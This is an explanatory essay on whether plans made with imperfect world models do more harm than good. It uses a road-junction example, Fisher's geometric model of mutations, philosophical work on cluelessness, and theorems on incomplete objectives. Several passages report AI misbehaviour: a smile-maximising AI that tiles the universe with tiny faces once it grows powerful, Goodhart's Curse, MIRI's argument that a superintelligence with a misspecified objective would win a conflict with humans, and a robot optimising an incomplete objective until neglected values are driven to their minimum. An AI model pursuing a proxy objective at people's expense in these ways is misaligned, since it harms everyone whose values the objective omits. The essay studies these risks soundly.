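# Does planning with an imperfect world model do more harm than good, and how accurate must the model be?

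## What does it mean for an imperfect plan to turn out badly?

Planning with a world model means predicting what each of several possible actions would lead to and choosing among them by comparing the predicted results. A planner is anything that chooses this way, such as a chess program, a navigation app, or a town's engineering department. The world model is whatever the planner uses to make its predictions. It may be a computer simulation, a set of equations, a road map with travel times, or an experienced engineer's sense of what tends to happen.

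Planners use models because trying things out in the real world is slow and expensive. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) makes this case for AI agents, systems that act over many steps rather than answer a single question. Trial and error worked for games, where a move takes almost no time or money. In machine-learning engineering, one action, such as training a model, can take days, and in scientific research, validating a result can take months. An agent that can try actions in a world model first avoids most of that delay and expense.

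No model of anything as complicated as a town is right in every respect, but planners act on their models anyway. Do such plans tend to leave things worse than no plan would, and how accurate must a model be before its plans are worth having? People confidently give opposite answers to the first question. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because people use "badly" to mean at least four different things.

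### A town and its junction

Suppose a town can leave a congested road junction alone or rebuild it to any of forty designs, some with roundabouts and some with traffic signals. An engineer uses a traffic model to predict how long people will wait under each design. The town wants to minimise the hours that road users lose on an average weekday five years from now, plus the cost of building, converted into hours.

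That measure is the town's objective, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For now, we assume it is correct, so an outcome with fewer lost hours really is better. The five years are the horizon, which is how far ahead the town counts results.

The default is what will happen if the town does not rebuild, which may differ from how things stand today. Suppose road users lose 350 hours a day now, and growing traffic will raise this to 400 in five years if the junction stays as it is. The default is then 400 hours a day. It also includes whatever other people would do in the meantime, such as a bypass the county is about to open.

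A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state of the world. Traffic signals follow a policy if they hold the green light longer whenever more than twenty cars are waiting. The town could also adopt a policy for the whole project, such as rebuilding one arm of the junction, counting the traffic for a year, and continuing only if the queues have shortened. A planner can compare policies the way it compares single actions, by predicting what each would lead to.

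### Four complaints about one roundabout

The model predicts that one roundabout design will cut the loss to 300 hours, the best score of all forty designs, and the town builds it. Five years later the actual loss is 380 hours, while one of the signal designs would have cut it to 340. Some drivers now avoid the roundabout by cutting through Mill Lane, where residents sleep badly as a result. The town's objective leaves out their lost sleep because it counts only hours lost on the road.

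| Complaint | What the complaint compares | Result at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | the outcome with the prediction | 380 against 300: 80 hours worse |
| Regret | the outcome with the best available plan | 380 against 340: 40 hours worse |
| Harm | the outcome with the default | 380 against 400: 20 hours better |
| Exclusion | the lives of people outside the objective, with and without the plan | Mill Lane is noisier |

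By the town's own objective, the roundabout did no harm, because the junction would have been worse without it. It could still be called a failure, since it missed its forecast by a wide margin, a better design was on the list, and road users lose more time than they did before the work began (380 hours against 350). From here on, harm means only an outcome worse than the default by the correct objective. *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital (an online reference site with many entries on AI alignment), uses the same comparison. It calls an AI beneficial if running it leads to an outcome that is better, by our true preferences, than not running it at all, and detrimental if the outcome is worse.

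People often mistake disappointment for harm, but a plan can turn out worse than predicted and still be a good plan. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a forum post on search and prediction, points out that when two strong chess engines play each other, both sometimes estimate that they have a small advantage. One side's advantage in chess is the other's disadvantage, so at least one engine is wrong. Each engine has been steering towards positions that its own evaluation rates highly, so some overrating is unsurprising, and an engine that overrates its position may still be playing superbly.

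A design that does harm always has at least as much regret. Leaving the junction alone is one of the town's options, so the best option is at least as good as that default, and a design that does worse than the default falls short of the best option by at least as much. A design can also have regret without doing harm, as the roundabout does.

Ĝ is the gain over the default that the model predicts, and G is the true gain. The town rebuilds only if Ĝ is above zero, and the plan does harm if G is below zero. A rebuild can therefore do harm only if the model overstates the gain by more than the size of the harm. For the roundabout, Ĝ was 100 hours (400 minus 300), and the model overstated the gain by 80. The plan would have been harmful if the model had overstated the gain by more than 100.

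Ĝ depends on two predictions, one about the design and one about the default. Suppose the roundabout had led to a loss of exactly 300 hours a day, as predicted, but the model had missed the county's bypass, which would have cut the loss at the old junction to 280. Nobody would have been disappointed with the roundabout, even though it would have done 20 hours of harm a day compared with keeping the old junction.

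The residents of Mill Lane are a harder case, because either of two faults could have caused their lost sleep, and the lost sleep alone doesn't show which. If their sleep matters and the objective gives it no weight, the objective is wrong. If a correct objective counts their sleep but the traffic model failed to predict that drivers would cut through, the model is at fault, and the lost sleep should count when judging whether the roundabout did harm.

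### Usually bad, or bad on average?

So far, each design has had only one possible outcome, which is a simplification. The outcomes of real plans are uncertain, and even a perfect model could often give only their probabilities. A plan can therefore be a good bet and still turn out worse than the default.

How often a plan does harm doesn't determine whether it does harm on average. Suppose a plan loses 50 relative to the default nine times in ten and gains 1,000 the other time. Its average result is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 50 = +55. If a hundred towns each carried it out, about ninety would regret it, but together they would gain about 5,500. A second plan gains 10 nine times in ten and loses 1,000 the other time, so its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If the hundred towns carried out this plan instead, about ninety would be content, but together they would lose about 9,100.

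So "most plans of this kind fail" and "plans of this kind do more harm than good" are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Small samples make the plans even harder to judge. Someone who looks at ten independent projects of the second type has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no failures, and will probably conclude that they are safe. The chance of seeing no successes in ten projects of the first type is also 35%.

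A planner that will face many such choices, and can survive the losses, should judge them by their average outcome. This assumes that the units measure what matters. If losing 1,000 would bankrupt a town and stop it from ever building again, the true loss is larger than 1,000, and a correct objective would use the larger figure.

### What "all else equal" holds fixed

To find out how an imperfect model affects a plan's value, we have to hold the objective, the planner's power and the starting point fixed, because each of them can cause or hide harm on its own.

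If the objective changes between two cases, harm caused by pursuing the wrong objective gets blamed on the model. The starting point also matters, because a junction close to gridlock is easier to improve than one that engineers have tuned for thirty years. The same flawed traffic model may do well at the first junction and badly at the second.

Power means the range of options open to the planner and the resources it has to carry them out. It is the hardest of the three to hold fixed in practice, because the planners with the best models often also have the largest budgets. A town that can only retime its traffic signals cannot do much harm with a poor model or much good with an excellent one. If it also had the money to demolish a neighbourhood, it could do more of both. *Context disaster* calls the harmful case "more options, more problems": an AI behaves well while it can choose only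 among a narrow set of policies, but picks something terrible once the set widens, even though its goal hasn't changed.

Even with all of this fixed, the town can make two comparisons. It can compare a plan with the default, keeping the model as it is, to decide whether to build, or compare a poor model with a better one to decide whether to pay for another traffic survey. A better model can be worth paying for even when a plan made with the poor one already beats the default.

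### Errors in the model, the search and the objective

A planner can go wrong in predicting outcomes, in ranking them by an objective, or in searching for the option with the best predicted outcome. *a bad optimizer is not good thing* (2016), a post on a blog about machine learning and language, describes the appeal of keeping such parts separate, so that one researcher can focus on writing a good objective function and leave the optimising to someone else. The post adds that separating them is never quite that simple.

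At the junction the three errors look like this:

- The model is wrong if it predicts 300 hours and the town gets 380, for instance because the model assumed that drivers would keep to their old routes.
- The search is at fault if the engineer has time to run only twelve of the forty designs, and the one with the best score is among the other twenty-eight.
- An objective that counts hours lost in cars and leaves out people on foot is wrong even if every prediction comes true.

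The engineer can check for the first error by counting traffic and for the second by letting the computer run longer. Traffic counts can't reveal the third, so someone has to look at an outcome the model predicted correctly and judge whether it was desirable.

An error in the search is the mildest of the three, and in one respect this can be proved. Suppose the model and the objective are perfect, and the engineer examines only a few designs but always includes the option of leaving the junction alone. The town then picks the option with the highest true expected value among those examined, which cannot be lower than the value of leaving the junction alone. A poor search by itself can therefore cause regret, but not harm on average. An error in the model or the objective removes this guarantee, because the highest-ranked option may no longer be the best of those examined.

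The errors also interact. A hurried search may miss the design that the model overrates most, but a thorough search will find it. This is one source of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

### Two opening positions

In a forum discussion about developing AI systems inside simulations, one commenter considered an AI with a learned world model, a planning engine and a utility function (a numerical objective) that programmers wrote by hand. The commenter assumed that the AI would learn the world model perfectly inside the simulation, but in the real world all three parts could be imperfect. The commenter accepted that some error in the model and the planning was inevitable, but held that such errors do not necessarily bias the system towards strongly pursuing the wrong goal, and perhaps cannot.

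This claim is about what the system aims at. A driver with a bad map is still trying to reach the right address, but may not arrive and may endanger others on the road. The comment is consistent with both outcomes.

Others expect imperfect optimisation to turn disastrous as its power grows. *Context disaster* illustrates the worry with an AI whose utility function rewards making smiles. While the AI is weak, its best way to produce smiles is to make people happy, and every test goes well. Later it gains the ability to build things molecule by molecule, and filling the universe with tiny smiling faces becomes the most efficient method. The article attributes part of the danger to "Goodhart's Curse". If a utility function only approximates what we value, choosing the options that score highest on it tends to select ones whose true value it overstates.

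*MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, similarly argues that if the objectives we assign a system do not fully capture what we want, its incentives will probably end up in catastrophic conflict with ours. It adds that a system much more intelligent than we are would probably win that conflict. *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, an essay about everyday decisions, makes the far milder claim that people usually act on an imperfect understanding of their purpose, so optimising more for it does not necessarily make things better.

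Humans already pursue many things that they would not want on reflection, and the world is tolerable, so not all imperfect optimisation ends in disaster. But the pessimists' claim is about what happens as power increases, and one tolerable case at the human level of power is weak evidence about higher levels.

The two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. The commenter was talking about errors in the model and the search, while the pessimists are mostly talking about errors in the objective. In the smile example, the AI's model of the world may be flawless. The AI foresees the tiny faces, and its objective favors them. Not every case in *Context disaster* is like this. In one, the trouble starts when a smarter AI takes stranger hypotheses seriously, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects come to dominate its decisions. Still, one could consistently believe that a powerful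 AI with a wrong objective is catastrophic, while an AI with the right objective and a wrong model is merely inefficient.

It is still disputed whether errors in the model can do the same damage as errors in the objective. One reason to think they can is that a planner's search compares policies only by a score that combines the two. The score of a policy π is the sum over possible outcomes o of p̂(o | π) × U(o), where p̂ is the probability the model assigns to the outcome and U is the value the objective gives it. Suppose one town cares about noise on Mill Lane but its model fails to predict the drivers cutting through, while another town's model predicts them but its objective gives noise no weight. Both towns would give the roundabout the same score and build it. The reasoning behind Goodhart's Curse requires only a score that approximates the true value and a search that picks high scores,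 so it seems to apply to both towns. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* makes a similar point about models: when a model is inadequate, predicted rewards can differ greatly from real ones, and in practice a stronger search makes this more likely.

A year later, both towns hear the traffic on Mill Lane. The town with the wrong model learns that something it cares about has gone wrong, so it can correct the model and put up a barrier, while the town with the wrong objective has no reason to do anything. How much this difference matters depends on how soon the damage shows and whether the town can still afford to undo it.

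## Is a random change more likely to make things worse?

A world model can be so poor that the scores it gives to options are unrelated to how well they would work. A planner that chooses the top-scoring option from such a model in effect picks at random, so it does as much harm as a random change would.

In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher worked out how likely a random mutation is to improve an organism that already works fairly well. He compared the organism to a microscope in focus. A hard knock to the lenses will almost certainly make the image worse, but a very slight nudge has nearly an even chance of sharpening it.

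### A random step in many dimensions

Suppose n numbers describe the town's junction, such as the length of each green light and the width of each lane. The current junction is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the best possible junction is another point at distance d. A change moves the junction a distance r in some direction. Fisher's model assumes that the junction's quality depends only on its distance from the best point, and that closer is better.

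If θ is the angle between the step and the straight line to the best point, the new distance d′ follows from the law of cosines:

d′² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The change is an improvement if d′ is smaller than d, so r² must be less than 2dr cos θ. Dividing both sides by 2dr gives the condition

cos θ > r/(2d)

The cosine is 1 for a step straight towards the best point, 0 for a step at right angles to that direction and −1 for a step directly away. A step at right angles always makes things worse, and longer steps have to point more accurately towards the best point to make things better.

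In a space with a large number of dimensions, n, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given line. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the line averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and roughly follows a normal distribution. The chance of improvement is therefore about 1 − Φ(r√n/(2d)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) state Fisher's result in this form in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*.

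| Length of step, r/d | Chance of improvement, n = 3 | Chance of improvement, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.6% |

Coin tosses show why the last figure is so low. Suppose each of a hundred settings is one unit away from its best value, so d is 10. The planner shifts every setting by half a unit and tosses a coin for each direction, so r is 5. A setting that moves the right way ends up 0.5 units off, and its squared error falls by 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. One that moves the wrong way ends up 1.5 units off, and its squared error rises by 1.25. Because a wrong move adds more error than a right move removes, the junction improves only if at least 63 of the hundred tosses come out right, which happens about 0.6% of the time. If the planner shifts each setting by only a tenth of a unit, a right toss lowers the squared error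 by 0.19 and a wrong one raises it by 0.21. Then 53 right tosses are enough, and the chance of getting at least that many is 31%.

If losses grow with the squared distance from the optimum, even the smallest random steps do harm on average. The cosine of the angle between the step and the direction to the optimum averages zero over all directions, so a step of length r raises the squared distance by r² on average. A step of 0.01d, where d is the current distance to the optimum, helps nearly half the time, but the average harm when it fails is slightly larger than the average gain when it succeeds.

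Fisher's model also predicts that complicated organisms adapt more slowly. According to Nichol and colleagues, the biologist H. Allen Orr found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits, and that the slowdown is milder when each mutation affects only some of them.

### What partial information adds

Suppose the planner's model carries some information, and its steps have a cosine of 0.3 with the direction of the best point. The steps are then about 73 degrees off that direction, which is still mostly sideways. By Fisher's condition, they improve the junction as long as r is below 0.6d. The improvement is largest when r is 0.3d, which leaves the junction 0.954d from the best point, about 5% closer than before.

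The same arithmetic for other cosines gives:

| Cosine | Steps help if shorter than | Best step | Distance left after the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2d | 0.1d | 0.995d |
| 0.3 | 0.6d | 0.3d | 0.954d |
| 0.5 | 1.0d | 0.5d | 0.866d |
| 0.9 | 1.8d | 0.9d | 0.436d |

Larger changes need better models. If a planner with a cosine of 0.3 redesigns the whole junction at once, taking a step of length d, it makes the junction worse. Any step shorter than 0.6d in the same direction would have improved it. This is one argument for keeping steps small as a precaution, but very small steps achieve little. The geneticist Motoo Kimura made a similar point about evolution. Tiny mutations are the most likely to help, but they help so little that chance often eliminates them. Kimura therefore concluded that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation, whereas Fisher had concluded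 that adaptation consists of a great many tiny changes.

In a hundred dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.3 only about once in 740 tries. If the planner can look again after each step, and each step has a cosine of 0.3 and the best length, fifteen steps halve the distance to the goal. A model that gives a negative cosine is worse than an empty one, because a step of any length then increases the distance.

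Fisher's model covers only undirected changes, and this extension is an illustration. A real planner doesn't know its cosine, which may be good for some changes and bad for others.

### What mutations show

Mutations are a good test of Fisher's model because they arise regardless of what the organism needs. Biologists measure a mutation's effect as a change in fitness, which is roughly how well its carriers survive and reproduce.

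*Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* estimated the effect of all 1,957 single-letter changes to one gene that alter its protein. About 67% were harmful, even counting only those that cut fitness to 0.6 of the original or less. Changes to the gene that left the protein the same had effects centred near zero. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes the established view that, across organisms, most new mutations are neutral or harmful and beneficial ones are rare.

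Biologists are less sure how many mutations do nothing. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that 6% of single-letter mutations in yeast do nothing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 94%. Measurement noise makes it hard to tell a tiny effect from none.

Fisher's model predicts that most mutations are harmful, but so would almost any theory in which organisms are well adapted. A stricter test is whether helpful mutations become more common or stronger when an organism starts further from its best state. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes an experiment in which bacterial populations evolved from six founders with defects of differing severity in the machinery that builds proteins. Descendants of the three least fit founders gained 5, 10 and 12 mutations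 specific to that machinery, and descendants of the other three gained none. The correlation with starting fitness was −0.993, but there were only six founders. The experiment also counted only mutations that had spread far enough to detect, so it is better evidence about the supply of useful mutations than about their share of all mutations.

The influenza virus shows a similar pattern when a drug makes its environment worse. In *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance*, the most helpful mutation had an estimated fitness advantage of 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it. The average advantage of helpful mutations was 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it, and the confidence intervals just touch.

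Simulations can start from much worse states than most living things could survive. *Distribution of fitness effects of mutations* found that in a simulated gene network with a thousandth of the maximum fitness, 37.9% of mutations helped and 62.1% did harm. *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules* found that helpful mutations were always less likely than harmful ones in simulated populations, and that the ratio depended strongly on how well optimised the population already was. Both results fit Fisher's prediction that a random change helps less than half the time, however bad the starting state.

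Most differences between plans and mutations favour plans. Engineers drew up the town's forty designs, so even a planner that picked one at random would get a junction that somebody competent thought workable. That is much safer than changing a junction's design at random. Evolution does have one advantage, which is that organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so a species can improve even though most mutations do harm. A town that builds a bad roundabout has to live with it or pay to remove it.

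The geometry is also simpler than most real problems. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* says it assumes that there is a single best combination of traits and that each mutation has the same effect wherever it occurs. Nichol and colleagues report several peaks in fourteen of fifteen measured maps of how combinations of mutations in an antibiotic-resistance gene affect fitness. If a junction also has several good designs, a long jump may land near another good one, and Fisher's formula understates the chance that the jump helps. Counting a junction's features also wouldn't give n. Even for organisms, *The geometry and genetics of hybridization* warns that treating all n dimensions as real traits is usually a mistake.

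### How well arranged is the world already?

In Fisher's formula, the danger of a change depends on r/d, the change's size relative to the distance from the best point, so the same change is riskier in a world that people have already arranged well. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that most places where a robot would work are already arranged this way. People have been acting in such a place for a long time, so it already suits them, and a robot is more likely to ruin it by acting than by doing nothing.

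Shah and colleagues give the example of a room with a vase in the middle. A simulated person, Alice, asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. Since Alice has walked around the room without breaking the vase, the robot can infer that she wants it intact. Their algorithm considers what Alice might have wanted, simulates how she would have acted in each case, and favours the wishes that would have left the room as the robot finds it. A robot using the algorithm avoided the vase, while one that followed only the literal instruction broke it.

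The experiment shows that the state of a room can reveal what people want. It doesn't measure how often actions ruin things, which is an assumption of the paper. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. A planner that looked only for traces of human effort would also miss things that suit people but that nobody arranged, such as the oxygen in the air.

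People may also overestimate how well things are arranged. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) collects evidence of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the current one. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with very reliable service chose to keep what they had, as did 58% of those with much less reliable service. In each group, fewer than 6% chose the other group's combination.

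Bostrom and Ord propose a test to detect the bias. Suppose a green light at the junction lasts 40 seconds, and an engineer thinks that 45 would be worse. The test is to ask the engineer about 35. If the engineer thinks that would be worse too, they are claiming that 40 seconds is a local optimum, a length that is better than slightly shorter or longer ones. Few of the possible lengths are local optima, so the engineer should explain why the present one is.

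A traffic light's current timing may be good because engineers have adjusted it for thirty years, much as evolution has adjusted the size of the human heart relative to the body. Staying put can also be justified when switching is expensive, which may be why the United States hasn't switched to the metric system, or when a change could lose much more than it could gain. But past adjustment is a weaker reason to keep something the same when conditions have changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but now harms many people, and a light that engineers timed for the traffic of 1995 may be wrong for today's.

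Fisher's geometry and the reversal test are compatible. A single setting can move in only two directions, and unless it is already at its best value, a small enough move in one of them helps. With many settings, a change and its exact opposite both do harm whenever the cosine lies between −r/(2d) and r/(2d). In a hundred dimensions, this is true of about 4% of directions for steps of 0.01d, 38% for steps of 0.1d and 99% for steps of 0.5d. Someone who rejects both a radical redesign and its opposite may therefore be unbiased. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for very large changes.

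The case for leaving things alone is weaker when they would change anyway. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, a toy train keeps moving around a track. A robot penalised for every departure from the original state stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays in one place. In another simulation, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and robots penalised for side effects let the battery run down.

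Since harm means a result worse than the default, d in Fisher's formula should be how far the junction will be from its best point at the horizon if nobody changes it. If growing traffic would double that distance, a random step's chance of helping rises from 31% to 40%. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) studies populations whose best state moves steadily away. Which mutations accumulate depends largely on how fast it moves relative to the population's capacity to adapt.

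Random change can be worthwhile on average, even though most changes fail, if the outcome without change is bad enough. *Evolutionary Invasion and Escape in the Presence of Deleterious Mutations* models a strain that must survive in surroundings where some of its mutations are lethal. A small amount of mutation always improves the strain's chance of survival if it would certainly die out otherwise. If the strain could survive as it is, mutation helps only when it might produce a much fitter strain.

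## Do the effects a planner fails to foresee cancel out?

Even a good model leaves out most of a plan's effects. The town's traffic model predicts queues, but a new roundabout will also affect which shops survive, where children walk to school and who meets whom at the crossing. The true gain over the default is G = F + H, where F is the gain from the effects the model covers and H is the gain or loss from everything else the objective counts. Suppose the model predicts F exactly, at 20 hours a day, and contains nothing about H.

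Many people would tell the town to ignore H. They would argue that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so these effects average zero and the expected gain from building is F. If this is right, a planner with a very incomplete model still does good on average, as long as it correctly predicts the few effects it covers.

### Cancelling in fact and cancelling on average

In *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that an act's unforeseen effects are far too large to ignore. He was criticizing consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), he reasoned that many of our most important acts, and a great many trivial ones, affect which people come to exist, that such acts plausibly have enormous effects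 nobody can trace, and that the effects we can foresee are tiny by comparison.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains how a trivial act can have far-reaching effects. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays a few other people by seconds, and they delay others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the child goes on to do is then partly a result of helping the old lady. A town that retimes its traffic lights changes the timing of thousands of people's journeys every day, with the same kind of effect.

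The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that an act's unforeseen effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves disagrees, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that the effects stay large but almost exactly offset one another. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, the steps partly cancel, but your average distance from the start still grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000.

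The same arithmetic gives the chance that the roundabout does harm. If F is 20 hours and each unforeseen effect adds or removes one hour at random, then with 100 unforeseen effects the town ends up worse off than under the default about 2% of the time. The chance rises to 42% with 10,000 effects and 49% with a million, though the average gain is 20 hours in every case. Greaves accepts that, when effects over all of time are counted, the act with the better foreseeable effects turns out to be the better act only about half the time.

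But a planner has to choose before any of this happens, so it needs the unforeseen effects to cancel only in expectation. Greaves argues that in simple cases they do. Perhaps helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. For every story of this kind, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her leads to the dictator. If E₁ and E₂ are two possible futures, V is their value, and each story has probability p, the two stories together contribute

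p × [V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + p × [V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0

to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

This argument doesn't need good accidents to be as common as bad ones. Even if nearly all hurricanes do harm, they don't count against the plan as long as it is no more likely than the default to cause one. But the argument doesn't cover the layout of the junction itself, because a careless rebuild disturbs thirty years of tuning and leaving the junction alone does not.

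Lenman had rejected the principle behind this kind of reasoning. Under this principle, called the Principle of Indifference, you treat possibilities as equally likely if your evidence favours none of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how you divide the possibilities. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each colour is a separate option. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors who interpret medical trials rely on something like it when they start from a neutral assumption about whether a drug works. The stories about the dictator also match each other detail for detail, so it seems arbitrary to believe one more than the other.

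### When the arguments on each side don't match

Greaves thinks a harder problem arises when there are reasons to expect a plan's unforeseeable effects to be systematically better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on estimates of how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. Saving those children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

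The case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so we don't have to give them equal weight. Similarly, shorter queues at the junction might bring shoppers into the centre, or they might encourage people to move further out and drive more. The town can't assume that these two effects would cancel out.

Greaves tentatively suggests representing such a state of mind with a set of probability estimates instead of one. The plan is better under some of these estimates, and the default is better under others. She also allows that a sceptic may be right that we should just settle on our best probabilities and act on them. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

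Track records can partly make up for a planner's failure to foresee effects. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though most distant consequences are unknown. If a hundred towns have already built roundabouts, their measured results include effects that no engineer predicted. Another town can learn from these results without knowing what caused them, provided that it resembles those towns and that the effects show up in something they measured.

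DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to consequences that have never occurred to us. The ones we have thought of aren't a random sample. People eager to act may think mostly of benefits, cautious people may think mostly of dangers, and what they read and whom they talk to also affects which consequences occur to them. An action that looks good given the effects we know about may therefore look quite different given all of them, and we don't know in which direction the sample is biased.

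The philosopher William MacAskill and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have objected that if we don't know the direction of the unknown effects, we should treat them as cancelling in expectation. DiGiovanni answers in a 2026 summary of his argument, also titled *Cluelessness*. Suppose the town starts by assuming an exact balance and then discovers that roundabouts frighten some cyclists off the road. The discovery is evidence about what else the town may have missed, so the balance is unlikely to remain exact. One commenter replied that the town should then revise its estimate and act on the new one. DiGiovanni answered that such evidence points in several directions at once, and that it is unclear what the overall revision should be.

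He proposes calling one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details. His example is research on keeping AI systems under control. He supposes that it could change the probability that AIs disempower humanity and colonise space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he made the numbers up, which is part of his point. With ranges like these, the research looks good on some estimates and bad on others, so his rule doesn't settle whether doing it is better than not doing it.

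Under this demanding rule, an expected gain of between −10 and +50 hours doesn't justify building a roundabout, and neither would a range of −1 to +50. Will Aldred's *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) reports on 76 essays written in response to DiGiovanni's argument. Magnus Vinding, one of the winners, objected to this sensitivity to outliers and proposed degrees of preference. One formula in his essay divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with a default of exactly zero, the roundabout would score 20/30, or about 0.67 in favour of building. A judge answered that the edges of such ranges are too vague to support even a graded verdict. The essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, but one of them was DiGiovanni.

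DiGiovanni's argument is about doing good impartially, for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. He accepts that in much simpler problems we understand the mechanisms well enough to compare options. The junction is closer to those problems, because the town's objective covers only five years and one road network. Even where his argument applies, it leaves the sign of H unknown and gives no reason to expect unforeseen effects to be harmful on average.

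### Shared resources

Unforeseen effects tend to be harmful when the things a planner ignores compete with the things it pursues. Suppose the town has ten road crews and assigns *a* of them to manage traffic and *b* to repair bridges. The true value of a split is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra crew on a task adds less than the one before. The town cares about its bridges, but its model wrongly predicts that they will stay in their present condition however many crews repair them. At the start, one crew manages traffic and nine repair bridges.

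| Split (a, b) | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (3, 7) | 4.73 | 4.38 |
| (5, 5) | 5.24 | 4.47 |
| (7, 3) | 5.65 | 4.38 |
| (9, 1) | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 6.16 | 3.16 |

The planner moves every crew to traffic because its predicted value rises with each move. True value also rises until the split is even, then falls. With one crew left on the bridges, the town is still no worse off than at the default, but moving that last crew leaves it 0.84 below the default. If the town had started at the even split, (5, 5), the same omission would have made even the first move harmful.

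Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their setup, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but a constraint limits how much of everything can exist at once, so giving up some of one attribute makes room for more of another. The robot changes the world step by step to raise its score on the incomplete objective, and eventually gets as close to the highest possible score as the constraint allows. They discuss gaps in the objective, but a gap in the world model has the same effect if the model predicts that the missing attribute never changes, as with the bridges.

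Their first theorem is that if the robot's process settles, every neglected attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by trading a little of a neglected attribute for something in its objective. This needn't be bad, since the neglected attributes might matter very little.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) If this holds, for any incomplete objective and any level of value, however low, the robot eventually pushes true value to that level or below, as long as a neglected attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, some incomplete objectives don't have this result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell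 show that diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition when the attributes contribute separately to value and to the constraint, and each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the shared resource.

The condition about falling far enough matters in practice. The number of bridge crews can't go below zero, so the worst possible result at the town is 3.16. If neglected bridges collapse and kill people, the worst possible result is actually much lower. The theorem describes only where the process ends, and the robot may do a lot of good before then.

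Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. True value is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The system begins with high diversity and well-being and pursues only revenue and engagement. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, and the same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers have it pursue. Dividing everything evenly between two attributes gives 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1, compared with a total of 20 if all four are set to 5.

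They also prove that small improvements in an incomplete objective are true improvements if the objective includes the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource and the robot wastes nothing. At (1, 9), adding a traffic crew raises value at a rate of 0.5 and losing a bridge crew lowers it at a rate of only 0.17, so following a model that ignores bridges improves the outcome. At (5, 5) the two rates are equal and the guarantee no longer holds.

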